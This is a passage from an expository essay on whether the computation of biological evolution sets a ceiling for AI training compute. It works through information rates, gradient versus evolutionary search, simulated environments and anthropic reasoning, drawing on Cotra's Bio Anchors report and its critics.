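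These many small shifts need not add much information. As in MacKay's model, information grows with the square of the shift, so moving a trait by one standard deviation adds only about 0.7 bits. Ten such shifts in unrelated traits would add about 7 bits, while a shift of ten standard deviations in a single trait would add about 72. Weak selection therefore adds a lot of information only if it favors the same direction for a long time.

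Selection on a variant often didn't stay steady. A variant of the gene TYK2 that greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost zero to about 9% frequency between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell back to 3%. Akbari and colleagues note that variants rarely spread to everyone during most of human evolution. If selection had always been as steady as it seems in the recent data, human populations would have far more fixed differences than they do. Either selection changes direction often or the past 10,000 years have been unusual, perhaps because farming changed people's diets and diseases. Either way, the recent rate is probably higher than the long-run rate for the same kind of variant.

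Other research gives reason for caution about the number of signals. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested 7,244 ancient and modern people from five regions of the world and found only 31 signals that met their threshold. They had fewer people in each region, which makes weak selection harder to detect, but the number of signals also depends on the methods used. Migration can easily look like adaptation. For example, *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* traces the height difference between northern and southern Europeans to steppe ancestry, not to selection.

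On this evidence, about 3×10^5 bits since the split seems much more plausible than 4×10^7. The main uncertainty is how many bits very weak selection added at sites where neither species comparisons nor ancient DNA can detect it.

### Computation per bit

Dividing evolution's computation by adaptive information gives the FLOP per bit. The table uses Cotra's count for all animal brains and the recount for our own lineage. The recount is based on an assumed 10,000 people at a time and 10^15 FLOP/s per brain.

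| Brains counted | Computation | Information counted | FLOP per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All animals since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | Constrained human genome, 6×10^8 bits | About 10^32 |
| Our lineage since the chimpanzee split | 2×10^33 FLOP | One bit per generation, 3×10^5 bits | About 10^28 |
| Our lineage since the chimpanzee split | 2×10^33 FLOP | Theoretical ceiling, 4×10^7 bits | About 10^26 |

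The ratio describes how much brain activity took place for each bit that selection added. It doesn't measure how much activity was needed to add a bit, because animals use their brains to find food and avoid predators, and selection acts only on the results. If every nematode had twice as many neurons but left the same number of offspring, the first ratio would double without any change to the human genome.

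Another problem with the first ratio is that it includes the brain activity of every worm and insect but leaves out the information selection added to their genomes. It also counts all the constrained DNA in the human genome, some of which is older than the first neuron. The ratios for our lineage match brains with genomes much better, though they still include information about the rest of the body. If only a tenth of the bits concerned the brain, the FLOP per brain-related bit would be ten times higher.

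Only one of the two lineage ratios depends on population size. One human brain performs about 8×10^23 FLOP during a 25-year generation. If the whole species gains one bit per generation, a population of 10,000 performs 10,000 times that much computation per bit, and a population ten times larger makes the ratio ten times higher. At the theoretical ceiling, when V is 0.01, each bit takes the computation of about 70 brains over a generation, whatever the population size.

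The figure of 70 holds only if every living person counts towards the effective population size. If 10 million people were alive but the effective size was only 10,000, both lineage ratios would be a thousand times higher, at roughly 10^29 and 10^31 FLOP per bit.

The choice of which brains to count affects these ratios most, as it did the totals for computation. Uncertainty about the human brain's FLOP/s could raise or lower the lineage ratios by a factor of 100, and the choice between one bit per generation and the ceiling changes them by about another factor of 100. The constrained share of the genome matters much less. Replacing 332 million letters with the 101 million that researchers can identify individually would raise the first ratio only about threefold.

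## Whether a low information rate makes the total a safe ceiling

Selection seems to have used between 10^26 and 10^32 FLOP of brain activity for each bit it added to our genome. One might conclude from this high figure that any better optimizer would need far less computation, which would make evolution's total a very safe ceiling.

Taken literally, this reasoning implies an implausibly low compute estimate for general intelligence. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train. If each parameter holds one bit, training took about 2×10^12 FLOP per bit. At that rate, the 6×10^8 bits in the constrained part of the human genome would require about 10^21 FLOP. GPT-3's training used 300 times as much and did not produce general intelligence. The number of FLOP needed per bit isn't fixed,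 so a claim that designers can beat selection needs other support.

### Reasons to think designers could beat selection

Cotra suggests two ways to improve on a simulation of natural selection. The first is to use smaller populations, since natural ones were probably far too large for an efficient search. If selection is near Hledík and colleagues' bound, the maximum gain per generation falls in proportion to population size, so a smaller population needs less compute per generation but more generations. The compute saved is much larger if real species gain only about one bit per generation whatever their population size.

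Her second suggestion is a test of fitness that depends less on luck. If survival rank has a correlation of 0.1 with good genes, a test without luck would make each generation of selection ten times as effective. Running every simulated life 100 times and averaging the results would raise the correlation to about 0.7, but that is only seven times the progress for 100 times the computation. To save computation, a designer needs a different kind of test, such as an hour of puzzles instead of a lifetime, and has to know that the puzzles measure the right ability.

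Selection is also poor at tuning its own mutation rate. A *fitness landscape* assigns a fitness to every possible genome, like a height to every point on a map, and a rugged landscape has many separate peaks. According to *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, populations on rugged landscapes tend to evolve low mutation rates that hold back later progress. A programmer running an evolutionary algorithm can set a higher rate.

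Pope (2023) describes a much larger inefficiency in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, a blog post about whether AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Selection updates the species' genes once in that time. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. If humans pass on even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, Pope calculates, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. At one bit per update, one part in 10,000 is only 15 kilobytes per person, or a few pages of text, so the assumption looks cautious for any society with writing.

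On this account, most of the computation in Cotra's total went into learning that was lost when each animal died. AI developers don't have to work this way. They usually spend most of their computation on training one large model, and they keep the result. Pope mentions a method that nested one learning process inside another and spent 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner one. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner process and got about the same performance.

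The comparison is limited because it counts updates without measuring what they achieve, and much of what an animal learns is local, such as where to find water. Many other animals also pass on some learned behaviour without anything like human progress, so fast learning can't fully explain that progress. More importantly for a compute estimate, the fast learner in the comparison is a brain that selection had already built. Its speed shows that good learning algorithms exist, but not how much searching it takes to find the first one.

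### Why a few bits can take a long search

Suppose a lock has 30 two-way switches and only one setting opens it. Identifying that setting takes only 30 bits of information, but a thief needs about half a billion tries on average, which works out to about 6×10^-8 bits per try. That rate is very low, but no thief could do better, because a failed try rules out just one setting.

Now suppose the lock also displays how many switches are in the right position. The thief can flip one switch at a time, keep each change that raises the number, and open the lock in about 30 tries. The answer still contains 30 bits. A thief who ignored the display and guessed at random would waste nearly all of the effort. A low rate is therefore evidence of waste only if a more informative signal exists for the same problem and the searcher could use it.

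Evolution as a whole can't have faced the plain lock. If Cotra's 10^21 worms were replaced once a week for 10^16 seconds, about 10^31 have lived. That many blind guesses would open a lock with about 100 switches, but the constrained part of our genome holds some 6×10^8 bits. Our own lineage had far fewer guesses. A population of 10^4 over the 3×10^5 generations since the chimpanzee split gives 3×10^9 individuals, enough to open one lock with about 31 switches. Real guesses were even more restricted, since a child's genome contains only a few dozen new mutations. Nearly all of our adaptive information must have arrived in small steps that selection could favour one by one, and designers could in principle follow a similar path.

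That doesn't make every step easy. Imagine a path with a million easy steps that take one try each, and three plain locks with 30 switches each. The locks account for only 90 of the path's roughly one million bits, but for more than 99.9% of the tries. A better optimizer that eliminated all the easy steps would hardly shorten the search. We can't tell from an average number of FLOP per bit whether evolution's path looked like this.

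### Which targets selection can reach

*Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) studies which searches are hard for selection. In its model, a genome has n sites with two variants each, and a population moves uphill in fitness by changing one site at a time. If no site's better variant depends on the rest of the genome, every uphill path reaches the single peak within n steps. But if each site's contribution to fitness depends on just two others, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long.

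Kaznatcheev also proves that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no evolutionary process can reach even a local peak in a reasonable time on every such landscape. This includes processes with sex, large populations and genetic drift. The climb can be slow even when there is only one peak. On some single-peaked landscapes, a route of fewer than n steps leads to the top from every starting point, but a population that picks at random among the available improvements will usually take vastly longer. University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* describes his 2019 *Genetics* paper, in which he compares such landscapes to a maze rather than a mountain.

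Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, asked how long a population takes to find a genetic sequence with a new function. On many fitness landscapes, the time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even if a broad slope leads towards the target.

These theorems prove that hard landscapes exist, but brains may not have evolved on one. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) notes that step-by-step search seems to find good solutions quickly in practice. Biologists have measured too little to settle whether this is true of genomes. The largest complete landscape in the survey that Kaznatcheev cites covered six sites. His results also concern the time needed to reach a peak. A lineage that never reaches one always has room to improve, and it can still become far more intelligent.

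Some landscapes are hard only for algorithms that can only move uphill. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, construct one from a chain of eight-site blocks, where each block interacts only with its neighbours. From a certain starting point, every uphill path is exponentially long. But an algorithm can solve the chain by working from one end to the other and recording the best arrangement so far for each setting of the few sites at the boundary. Its work grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

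Here a designer could beat selection by an astronomical factor, but the faster algorithm requires information about which sites interact and how strongly. A programmer who can only run a candidate brain and read off its score lacks that information, and so is in much the same position as selection.

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant made a similar distinction in *Evolvability* (2009) between targets that selection can and can't reach. In his model, an organism has to respond correctly to n conditions, such as whether each of n proteins is present. Selection depends only on the organism's average agreement with the ideal response. Valiant calls a type of response evolvable if selection can reliably get close to the ideal with a population size and number of generations that grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

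One evolvable type is a rule such as "respond only if proteins 1 and 4 are both present". If all combinations of conditions are equally common, selection can build the rule by adding, deleting or swapping one protein at a time, because there is a detectable path of improvement. The number of generations needed grows only slightly faster than in proportion to n.

A parity rule, which is to respond if an odd number of proteins from some hidden group are present, is not evolvable. Every wrong choice of group agrees with the right one exactly half the time, so a nearly correct guess scores no better than any other wrong guess. With 100 proteins there are 2^100 possible groups, or about 10^30, and selection has nothing to guide it among them. The plain lock poses the same problem, but here a more informative signal exists. A learner that sees the correct response in individual cases can treat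 each case as an equation, and a little over 100 cases are usually enough to solve for the group.

Parity therefore shows that a low information rate can result from the poor signal available to selection, even when the problem itself is easy. But parity is easy only with both the right data and the right algorithm. Standard neural network training also struggles with large parity problems, so AI developers don't automatically get every advantage that selection lacks.

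Valiant thinks evolution built complex organisms through what he calls evolvable target pursuit. Simple responses evolve first, and later ones use them as building blocks, as long as each stage is itself useful. So the order of the targets is part of the solution. A designer who skips the intermediate stages might face a problem that selection never had to solve all at once.

### What a gradient adds

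Natural selection's only feedback is the number of surviving offspring. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* describes this as a one-dimensional bottleneck, which evolution shares with reinforcement learning, the training of AI models by reward. The standard way to train a neural network uses a *gradient*, which gives a direction of improvement for every parameter at once. Backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates the gradient, takes about as much compute as running the model two more times.

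Evolution strategies, a family of search methods that imitate selection, do without gradients. They make many copies of a model, add different random noise to the parameters of each, and score the copies. The model then moves towards the noise that scored well:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × average of (score × noise)

Each score affects every parameter, much as recombination lets one death remove many variants. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that for very large models and small enough noise, the step points along the gradient when averaged over all possible noise. A step based on a small sample can point far from the gradient. If all the parameters of a billion-parameter model mattered equally, a step based on 30 copies would be almost entirely random, with only about 0.02% of its length along the gradient.

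Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used an evolution strategy to further train seven language models on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression with a given result. The models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and were already trained on text. The strategy worked with only 30 copies per step, although researchers had generally expected evolution strategies to fail on models this large. It raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 and 21 points for two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. In most cases it needed less than a fifth as many scored answers to match the accuracy of reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it works because only a few directions among the billions of parameters matter for such a task.

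Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, which builds the noise from much smaller matrices and makes the method up to 100 times faster for large numbers of copies. They used it on Countdown and to train a small language model from scratch.

| Task | Evolution strategy | Comparison | Held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 3-billion-parameter model (Qiu and colleagues) | 60.5% correct | 32.5% with GRPO | Answers scored |
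| Countdown, 1.5-billion-parameter model (Sarkar and colleagues) | 35% correct | 23% with GRPO | Hardware and time |
| Learning to predict text from scratch (Sarkar and colleagues) | 3.40 bits per byte | 3.58 with backpropagation | Text per training step |

In the last row, where lower is better, the evolution strategy scored better than backpropagation, but it used over a million copies and about 180 times as many GPU-hours. That ratio is only a rough guide to how much compute gradients save, because the two models had different architectures and one stored its parameters as 8-bit integers while the other used 32-bit numbers.

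The method is still improving. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) replaced EGGROLL's two trials for each random direction with one. Given the same amount of time, the new version did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests of further training, on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and was never significantly worse.

The Countdown results narrow the gap between selection and gradients mainly where feedback is scarce. Both experiments started with models already trained by backpropagation on large amounts of text. GRPO also learns from only one score per answer. Backpropagation can compute how to make a successful answer more likely, but the score contains no information about how to fix a wrong one.

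Text prediction gives much richer feedback, because each word shows the model what it should have predicted. For the small model in the table, a page of 3,000 characters contains about 10,000 bits of surprise, whereas marking an answer right or wrong gives at most one bit. Gradients are most valuable when each example contains this much to learn.

Evolution had no signal comparable to the text that developers train on. That text exists because intelligent people wrote it, so its usefulness doesn't show that intelligence would be easy to find from scratch. But developers already have the text, so a forecast of training compute can take it into account, as long as learning to predict it helps with the abilities being forecast.

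Developers can also improve the guesses. Qiu and colleagues mention research in which language models write the variations that an evolutionary search tests. In one such system, AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model reads earlier programs and their scores, then proposes changes. Automatic tests score the new programs, and the best ones become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method.

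The lock example shows how much good guesses help. If a thief has a 90% chance of guessing each of the 30 switches correctly, the chance of getting all of them right is about 4%, and the lock opens after about 24 tries instead of half a billion. The feedback is as poor as before, so the whole reduction comes from prior knowledge. A fair comparison with evolution would have to include the computation used to train the language model that supplies this knowledge. The approach also needs tests that run quickly and measure the right thing, which are much easier to write for matrix multiplication than for general intelligence.

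### The few bits that build a learner

Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network whose architecture and learning rule people have already chosen. Natural selection also had to find the equivalents of the architecture and learning rule. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador emphasised this in 2019 with the idea of a *genomic bottleneck*. The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so it has to store compact rules for growing them.

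The human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10^14 synapses would take nearly 4×10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the genome's storage capacity. What selection stored in the genome must therefore be more like a short program for building a brain that can learn, together with some inborn behaviour. Zador argued that animals depend heavily on inborn structure, which would help to explain why they learn so much from so little experience.

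A short program can be very hard to find. A small change to a growth rule may alter billions of connections, and its value may become clear only after years of learning. Cotra doubted that designers could search a space as compact as the genome. A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, running at roughly the speed of a brain, would use each parameter millions of times per step, compared with 1 to 100 times in the neural networks of 2020. She saw little evidence that gradient methods could search such a space well, or even be used there at all. The advantage that gradients have in text prediction may therefore be smallest in the part of the problem where selection mattered most.

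There are signs that selection did this part well. Cotra estimates that GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. She also cites a brief investigation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which found that human technologies typically cost 3 to 5 orders of magnitude more to make than their natural counterparts and use 1 to 3 orders of magnitude more energy. The comparison is informal, but it suggests that a slow, wasteful search can still produce designs that engineers struggle to match.

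AI developers may not need a learner as efficient as the one evolution produced. They can make up for a less efficient learner with more data, as they did with GPT-3. They also found backpropagation and today's network architectures by thinking and experimenting, without anything like evolution's search. If 100,000 researchers had each worked on the problem for 30 years, their brains would have performed about 10^29 FLOP, a trillionth of Cotra's total. This figure excludes the computation evolution used to produce those brains, but future AI researchers will start with such brains too. We don't yet know whether the learners people can find this way are good enough for general intelligence, or whether some of the missing information can be found only by brute-force search.

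### What the low rate supports

Natural selection's low information rate doesn't change how much compute it would take to replay evolution. A simulation with smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness would need less compute, but each of these changes weakens the reason to expect that it would produce general intelligence, as evolution did.

The low rate makes the soft ceiling more believable, because selection had a poor signal and developers have richer signals for at least some of the same abilities. Developers don't need an advantage at every step. Where a problem gives no signal of partial progress, they can fall back on trial and error, and selection had no better method. But trial and error stays within the ceiling only if each trial, including any simulated body and surroundings, takes no more compute than the brain activity that the total counts.

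If gradients extract more from each FLOP than selection did, the central estimate should be below 10^41. We can't work out how far below from FLOP per bit, or from the factor of 180 found in one small language model. The disadvantage of working without gradients could be far larger in a bigger model with more directions that matter, and it can disappear when the only feedback is a score.

Cotra had another reason for leaving her curve in place. Moving it down by several orders of magnitude would put its centre below about 10^38 FLOP, her median for training a brain-sized network with ordinary gradient methods on tasks that last about a year. She found that odd, because the evolution anchor is meant for the case in which such methods turn out to be less efficient than expected. Her point suggests that a forecaster who is convinced that gradient methods are more efficient than selection should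 mostly shift weight from the evolution anchor to estimates based on training itself, rather than lower the anchor's curve.

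## Adding the environment and the space of possible brains

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP covers only the neurons, but what a fish's neurons do depends on the water, the food in it and the other fish. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that a re-run of evolution would also have to simulate the world around the animals. He compares this to running AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, where the computer has to keep track of the board as well as run the program. A Go board takes almost no computation, but a world in which intelligence could evolve might take a great deal.

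Sempere accepts most of the argument from evolution. He thinks a complete re-run of evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans, and he doesn't object to the way Cotra counts neurons. But nobody knows how much computation one would take. To find out, he thinks we would need to know the least detailed world in which natural selection could produce intelligence, and how much computation it would take to simulate that world.

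### From a video game to every atom

Sempere's low example is Minecraft, a video game set in a world made of blocks. The home computer recommended for running it can perform about 5×10^11 FLOP/s. His high example is a £1.2 billion supercomputer for simulating the atmosphere, which performs 6×10^16 FLOP/s. He adds that simulating everything beneath the atmosphere would take more compute.

Ahuja and Schmidt calculated totals for these examples by assuming that the hardware runs for the whole of evolution, or 10^16 seconds. Minecraft would take 5×10^27 FLOP. For the atmosphere, they used Japan's Earth Simulator, which has a top speed of 4×10^13 FLOP/s, and got 4×10^29 FLOP. Sempere's faster supercomputer would have given 6×10^32 FLOP. Each total is for a single simulated world, and all three are negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP.

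Simulating the atmosphere should take even less compute than this, because a simulation doesn't have to run in real time. The Earth Simulator simulated a day of weather in 25 minutes, using about 4×10^16 FLOP. That is 5×10^11 FLOP per simulated second, the same as for the Minecraft computer, so 4×10^29 is about 90 times too high. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that their method overstates the compute needed. A bigger problem is that no animal could live in either world as it stands. A weather model divides the planet into cells several kilometres wide and contains no food.

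At the other extreme, in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the blogger meanderingmoose estimates the cost of simulating the whole living world at the molecular level, since that is the level at which DNA changes:

10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 1 FLOP per atom per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

The post gives 10^70, but its factors multiply to 10^60, the corrected figure that Ahuja and Schmidt use. Even the energy-based total of 10^45 FLOP is 15 orders of magnitude lower than 10^60.

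Three of the factors are little more than placeholders. For almost all of the period, there were far fewer than 10^10 people. The post doesn't explain the factor of 10^6, which brings the number of atoms to 10^44. That is about half the number in the atmosphere and less than a thousandth of the number in the oceans. One FLOP per atom per second is also far too low, as meanderingmoose concedes. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, so even one operation per atom per step would raise the total to 10^75. On the other hand, Ahuja and Schmidt doubt that every atom in every human body mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

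The table adds a few cases between the extremes.

| Simulated world | FLOP/s | Total over 10^16 seconds | Compared with 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft-like world | 5×10^11 | 5×10^27 | Negligible |
| One atmosphere, on Sempere's supercomputer | 6×10^16 | 6×10^32 | Negligible |
| A Minecraft-like world for each of 10^10 large animals | 5×10^21 | 5×10^37 | 0.05% |
| A graphics card (10^12 FLOP/s) for every 10-metre square of the Earth | 5×10^24 | 5×10^40 | Half |
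| A Minecraft-like world for each of 10^21 nematodes | 5×10^32 | 5×10^48 | 50 million times |
| 10^44 atoms at 1 FLOP/s each | 10^44 | 10^60 | 10^19 times |

The totals differ by more than 30 orders of magnitude, almost entirely because the simulations include different amounts of detail. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that would be sufficient, and made little progress. One idea was to include only what our sharpest-sensed ancestor could perceive, but this would leave out microbes, which affected how our ancestors evolved even though none of them could see them. They also noticed that if they simulated a smaller, simpler world, they would be estimating what someone thinks might be enough to produce intelligence instead of what evolution took, which would defeat the purpose.

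This makes 10^41 FLOP hard to defend as an estimate of the compute needed to replay evolution, since only a complete replay would be nearly certain to work. A replay that simulated every molecule would take at least 10^60 FLOP, which is too much to be useful in a forecast. A simplified replay would take less compute and might still work, but each simplification makes our own existence weaker evidence that it would.

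### An equal budget for the surroundings

A commenter on Sempere's post defended Cotra's figure by working out how much physics it could cover. Simulating the neurons takes 10^25 FLOP/s, so using the same amount for the environment would only double the total. The Earth's surface is about 5×10^14 square metres, so this would provide 2×10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, or 2×10^12 for a plot 10 metres on each side. That is roughly one or two high-end graphics cards per plot, enough for a fairly detailed physics simulation. A programmer could reduce the total further by using a smaller planet and less compute for empty areas. Another participant replied that animals and objects moving between plots would complicate the simulation, and that the world might not stay consistent if empty areas received too little compute.

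Whether a graphics card or two is enough depends on what lives in the plot. If 10^21 nematodes are spread evenly over the planet, each plot has 200 million of them, and the budget per worm is small:

10^25 FLOP/s ÷ 10^21 worms = 10^4 FLOP/s per worm

With that much, a computer could update 100 numbers ten times a second, using ten operations for each. The numbers might describe the temperature, the moisture and a few chemicals near the worm, but hardly the soil it crawls through or the way its body bends. The budget goes much further if the simulation has to provide surroundings only for large animals:

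10^25 FLOP/s ÷ 10^10 animals = 10^15 FLOP/s per animal

That is 2,000 times the speed of the Minecraft computer. The commenter thought that half as much would give every human-sized creature nearly photorealistic surroundings, and preferred the second version because the worms probably don't matter much.

That may be right, but if the worms don't matter, their neurons shouldn't be in the count either. Doubling the total to cover the environment gives each animal as much computation for its surroundings as for its brain. On Cotra's figures, simulating a worm's brain takes 10^11 times less computation than simulating a human's, and a worm's surroundings are surely not simpler by nearly that much. So doubling is least likely to be enough for the tiny animals that account for most of the total. A designer who leaves them out can probably simulate a good world for large animals with 10^41 FLOP,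 but the simulation would no longer be a replay of evolution as it happened.

Simulating bodies also takes compute, and a rough calculation supports Cotra's worry about how much simulating DNA would require. *C. elegans* has about 1,000 cells and 20,000 genes. Updating the activity of every gene in every cell once a minute, using one operation per update, would take about 3×10^5 FLOP/s, or 30 times the compute allotted to the worm's nervous system. One commenter on Sempere's post made a similar point about immune systems, which solve hard problems without neurons, so their computation would have to be counted as part of the environment.

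The effect on the central estimate depends on the size of the correction. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the post for Sempere, suggested that an environment that adds 10% to the compute is within the model's precision. Leaving the environment out would be concerning if it needed as much compute as the neurons, a mistake if it needed ten times as much, and a disaster if it needed 10^10 times as much. That scale seems a little strict for Cotra's curve, which has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. Multiplying the total by 30 would move the middle of the curve by only 1.5 orders of magnitude. Simulating a Minecraft-like world for every worm would move it by almost eight, which would leave the old curve of little use.

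### Environments for other kinds of training

Sempere's objection may not be specific to evolution. All of Cotra's estimates assume that running the model takes far more computation than running whatever it trains on. She is confident of this for text, images and code, which take almost no computation to supply. She is less sure about training by reward in a rich simulated world, but still thinks it likely. As she understood it in 2020, programs that play video games used roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and the programs could be made much larger. If a task needs several intelligent agents, they can all be copies of the same model. She also estimates a 10% chance that training would take more computation than the evolution anchor allows. That estimate assumes "access to the requisite data and environments", so it excludes the chance that a suitable world is unavailable.

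Critics in the discussion found this assumption easier to accept for the other anchors, which resemble the way developers already train AI. One person replied that training on the scale of the evolution anchor needn't involve a realistic world and might instead mean playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time. That person and a critic who responded agreed that either could be true and that they would need more evidence to decide.

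The soft ceiling depends mainly on which abilities developers can train without simulating a world. Supplying text takes little compute, but a fixed record can't react to what a model does, and a dataset covering every possible action and its consequences would be impossibly large. Developers could instead let the model act in the real world, as animals did, but the real world can't be sped up. The soft ceiling might therefore fail mainly for abilities that require extensive trial and error in environments that take a lot of compute to simulate.

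The compute needed for simulation may also fall more slowly than the compute needed for training. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, Cotra expects better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years, until the requirement for the evolution anchor is a hundred-thousandth of what it was in 2020. Those rates are based on progress in machine learning, and a critic in the discussion saw little reason to expect the same of physics simulations.

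The difference could be large. Suppose that simulating the neurons and simulating the environment each took 10^41 FLOP in 2020. If algorithms improve as much as Cotra allows but simulations of the environment don't improve at all, the neurons will eventually take 10^36 FLOP and the environment will still take 10^41. Including the environment would then multiply the total by about 100,000, instead of doubling it as it did in 2020. Cheaper chips would help with both parts equally, so they wouldn't close the gap. The commenter who had defended the equal budget replied that Cotra's spreadsheet has a separate rate of progress for each anchor. Readers can therefore enter a slower rate, but that doesn't justify the published one.

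### A space that contains brains

Even with a suitable environment, a designer has to decide what kinds of brain the search may produce. Jennifer Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) argues that nobody knows how to do this. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise her argument, a re-run of evolution needs a complex environment, a space of possible brain designs and some form of body to connect the two. Lin is more worried about the space of designs than about the environment, which she expects to use a significant part of the computation but not to be a technological obstacle, given the state of virtual reality.

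Natural selection didn't have to define the space of possible brains, because DNA and chemistry determined which brains a mutation could produce, and these turned out to include human brains. A programmer does have to define the space, and Lin thinks the one evolution searched was far broader than the algorithms of 2020, "in a way that we don’t even know how to specify". Signals in the brain travel both forwards and backwards between regions, and the brain's structure changes during life. The rules governing its moment-to-moment activity also seem more complicated than those of an artificial network.

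The space has to be broad enough to include something like a brain, but if it is too broad, the search may never end. Lin suggests that researchers could define a space that includes brains and then estimate the compute needed to search it by various methods, with a brute-force check of every design as the upper bound. But that bound would be useless for any realistic space. If testing a design takes one human lifetime of brain activity, or 10^24 FLOP, then 10^41 FLOP allows 10^17 tests, enough to try every combination of only about 56 yes-or-no design choices.

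Automated searches can look more capable than they are because their designers already know what a good answer looks like. Co-Reyes and colleagues, for example, searched for new reinforcement learning algorithms and rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method. But they had deliberately chosen a search language that could express existing algorithms. Nobody can choose a search language for general intelligence this way without some idea of which designs would work.

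One critic of Lin's review thought that she and Cotra disagreed about how likely it is that the brain depends on some special design that lies outside current algorithms and that an imitation of evolution would miss. The critic put Lin's probability at about 50% and Cotra's at more like 10%, and considered even 5% generous, given the progress of AI and what we know about the brain. Lin accepted this description of the disagreement. She replied that as long as people can choose this probability freely, it may matter more to their forecasts than anything Cotra calculated. Her argument is strongest if general intelligence needs something quite specific to brains, but developers could use any other design that works.

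Lin's objection applies as soon as a designer saves computation by replacing cells and genes with an artificial network, because the designer must then choose which networks are possible. It doesn't affect a replay that simulates every molecule, since the simulated DNA would reproduce evolution's space of designs. The less of the chemistry a replay includes, the more its success depends on the designer's choice. The soft ceiling is open to the same objection, because designers can't match selection if their search leaves out every design that would work. For the central estimate, a forecaster who shares Lin's doubts should give more probability to the case in which none of Cotra's anchors is enough, rather than move the curve upwards, because more computation can't find a design that isn't in the space.

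## Correcting for luck in the evolution of intelligence

A replay of evolution could fail even with a perfect environment and the right space of possible brains, because intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^20 planets that start out like Earth. Simulating one such planet would almost certainly produce no intelligent animals. Simulating 10^20 of them would take 10^61 FLOP, using Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP each.

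We would find that intelligence had evolved in our history however unlikely that was, because observers exist only in worlds where it did. Philosophers call this bias an *observation selection effect*. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with odds of one in 10^1000 that intelligence evolves.

### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom compare two answers. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers in some group, such as all evolved intelligent beings. The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

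In their example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this, and you learn that your room is one of the first ten. Under SSA alone, heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads but only 1% of people are after tails. SIA first makes tails 100 times as likely as heads, because 100 times as many people would exist. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then cancels this out, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

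Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, our existence is no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because every member of that class would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet. Under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that intelligence evolves on every planet or on one planet in 10^20 would come to think the first possibility 10^20 times as likely as the second.

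Shulman and Bostrom don't treat SIA as settling the matter, because it has implications that are hard to accept. For example, SIA requires anyone who gives even the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. SIA also doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence, because if intelligence arose quickly and often, few observers would find themselves on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no sign of anyone else. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, as long as most of the resources that could support observers end up in use. Even a rate of one planet in 10^20 might be compatible with SIA, if the few civilisations that arise spread across many galaxies.

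### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under SSA, the selection effect hides how hard a development was only if our own evolution needed it. Our ancestors had to evolve nervous systems or we wouldn't be here, but we could have existed without clever octopuses. Intelligence outside our lineage is therefore evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

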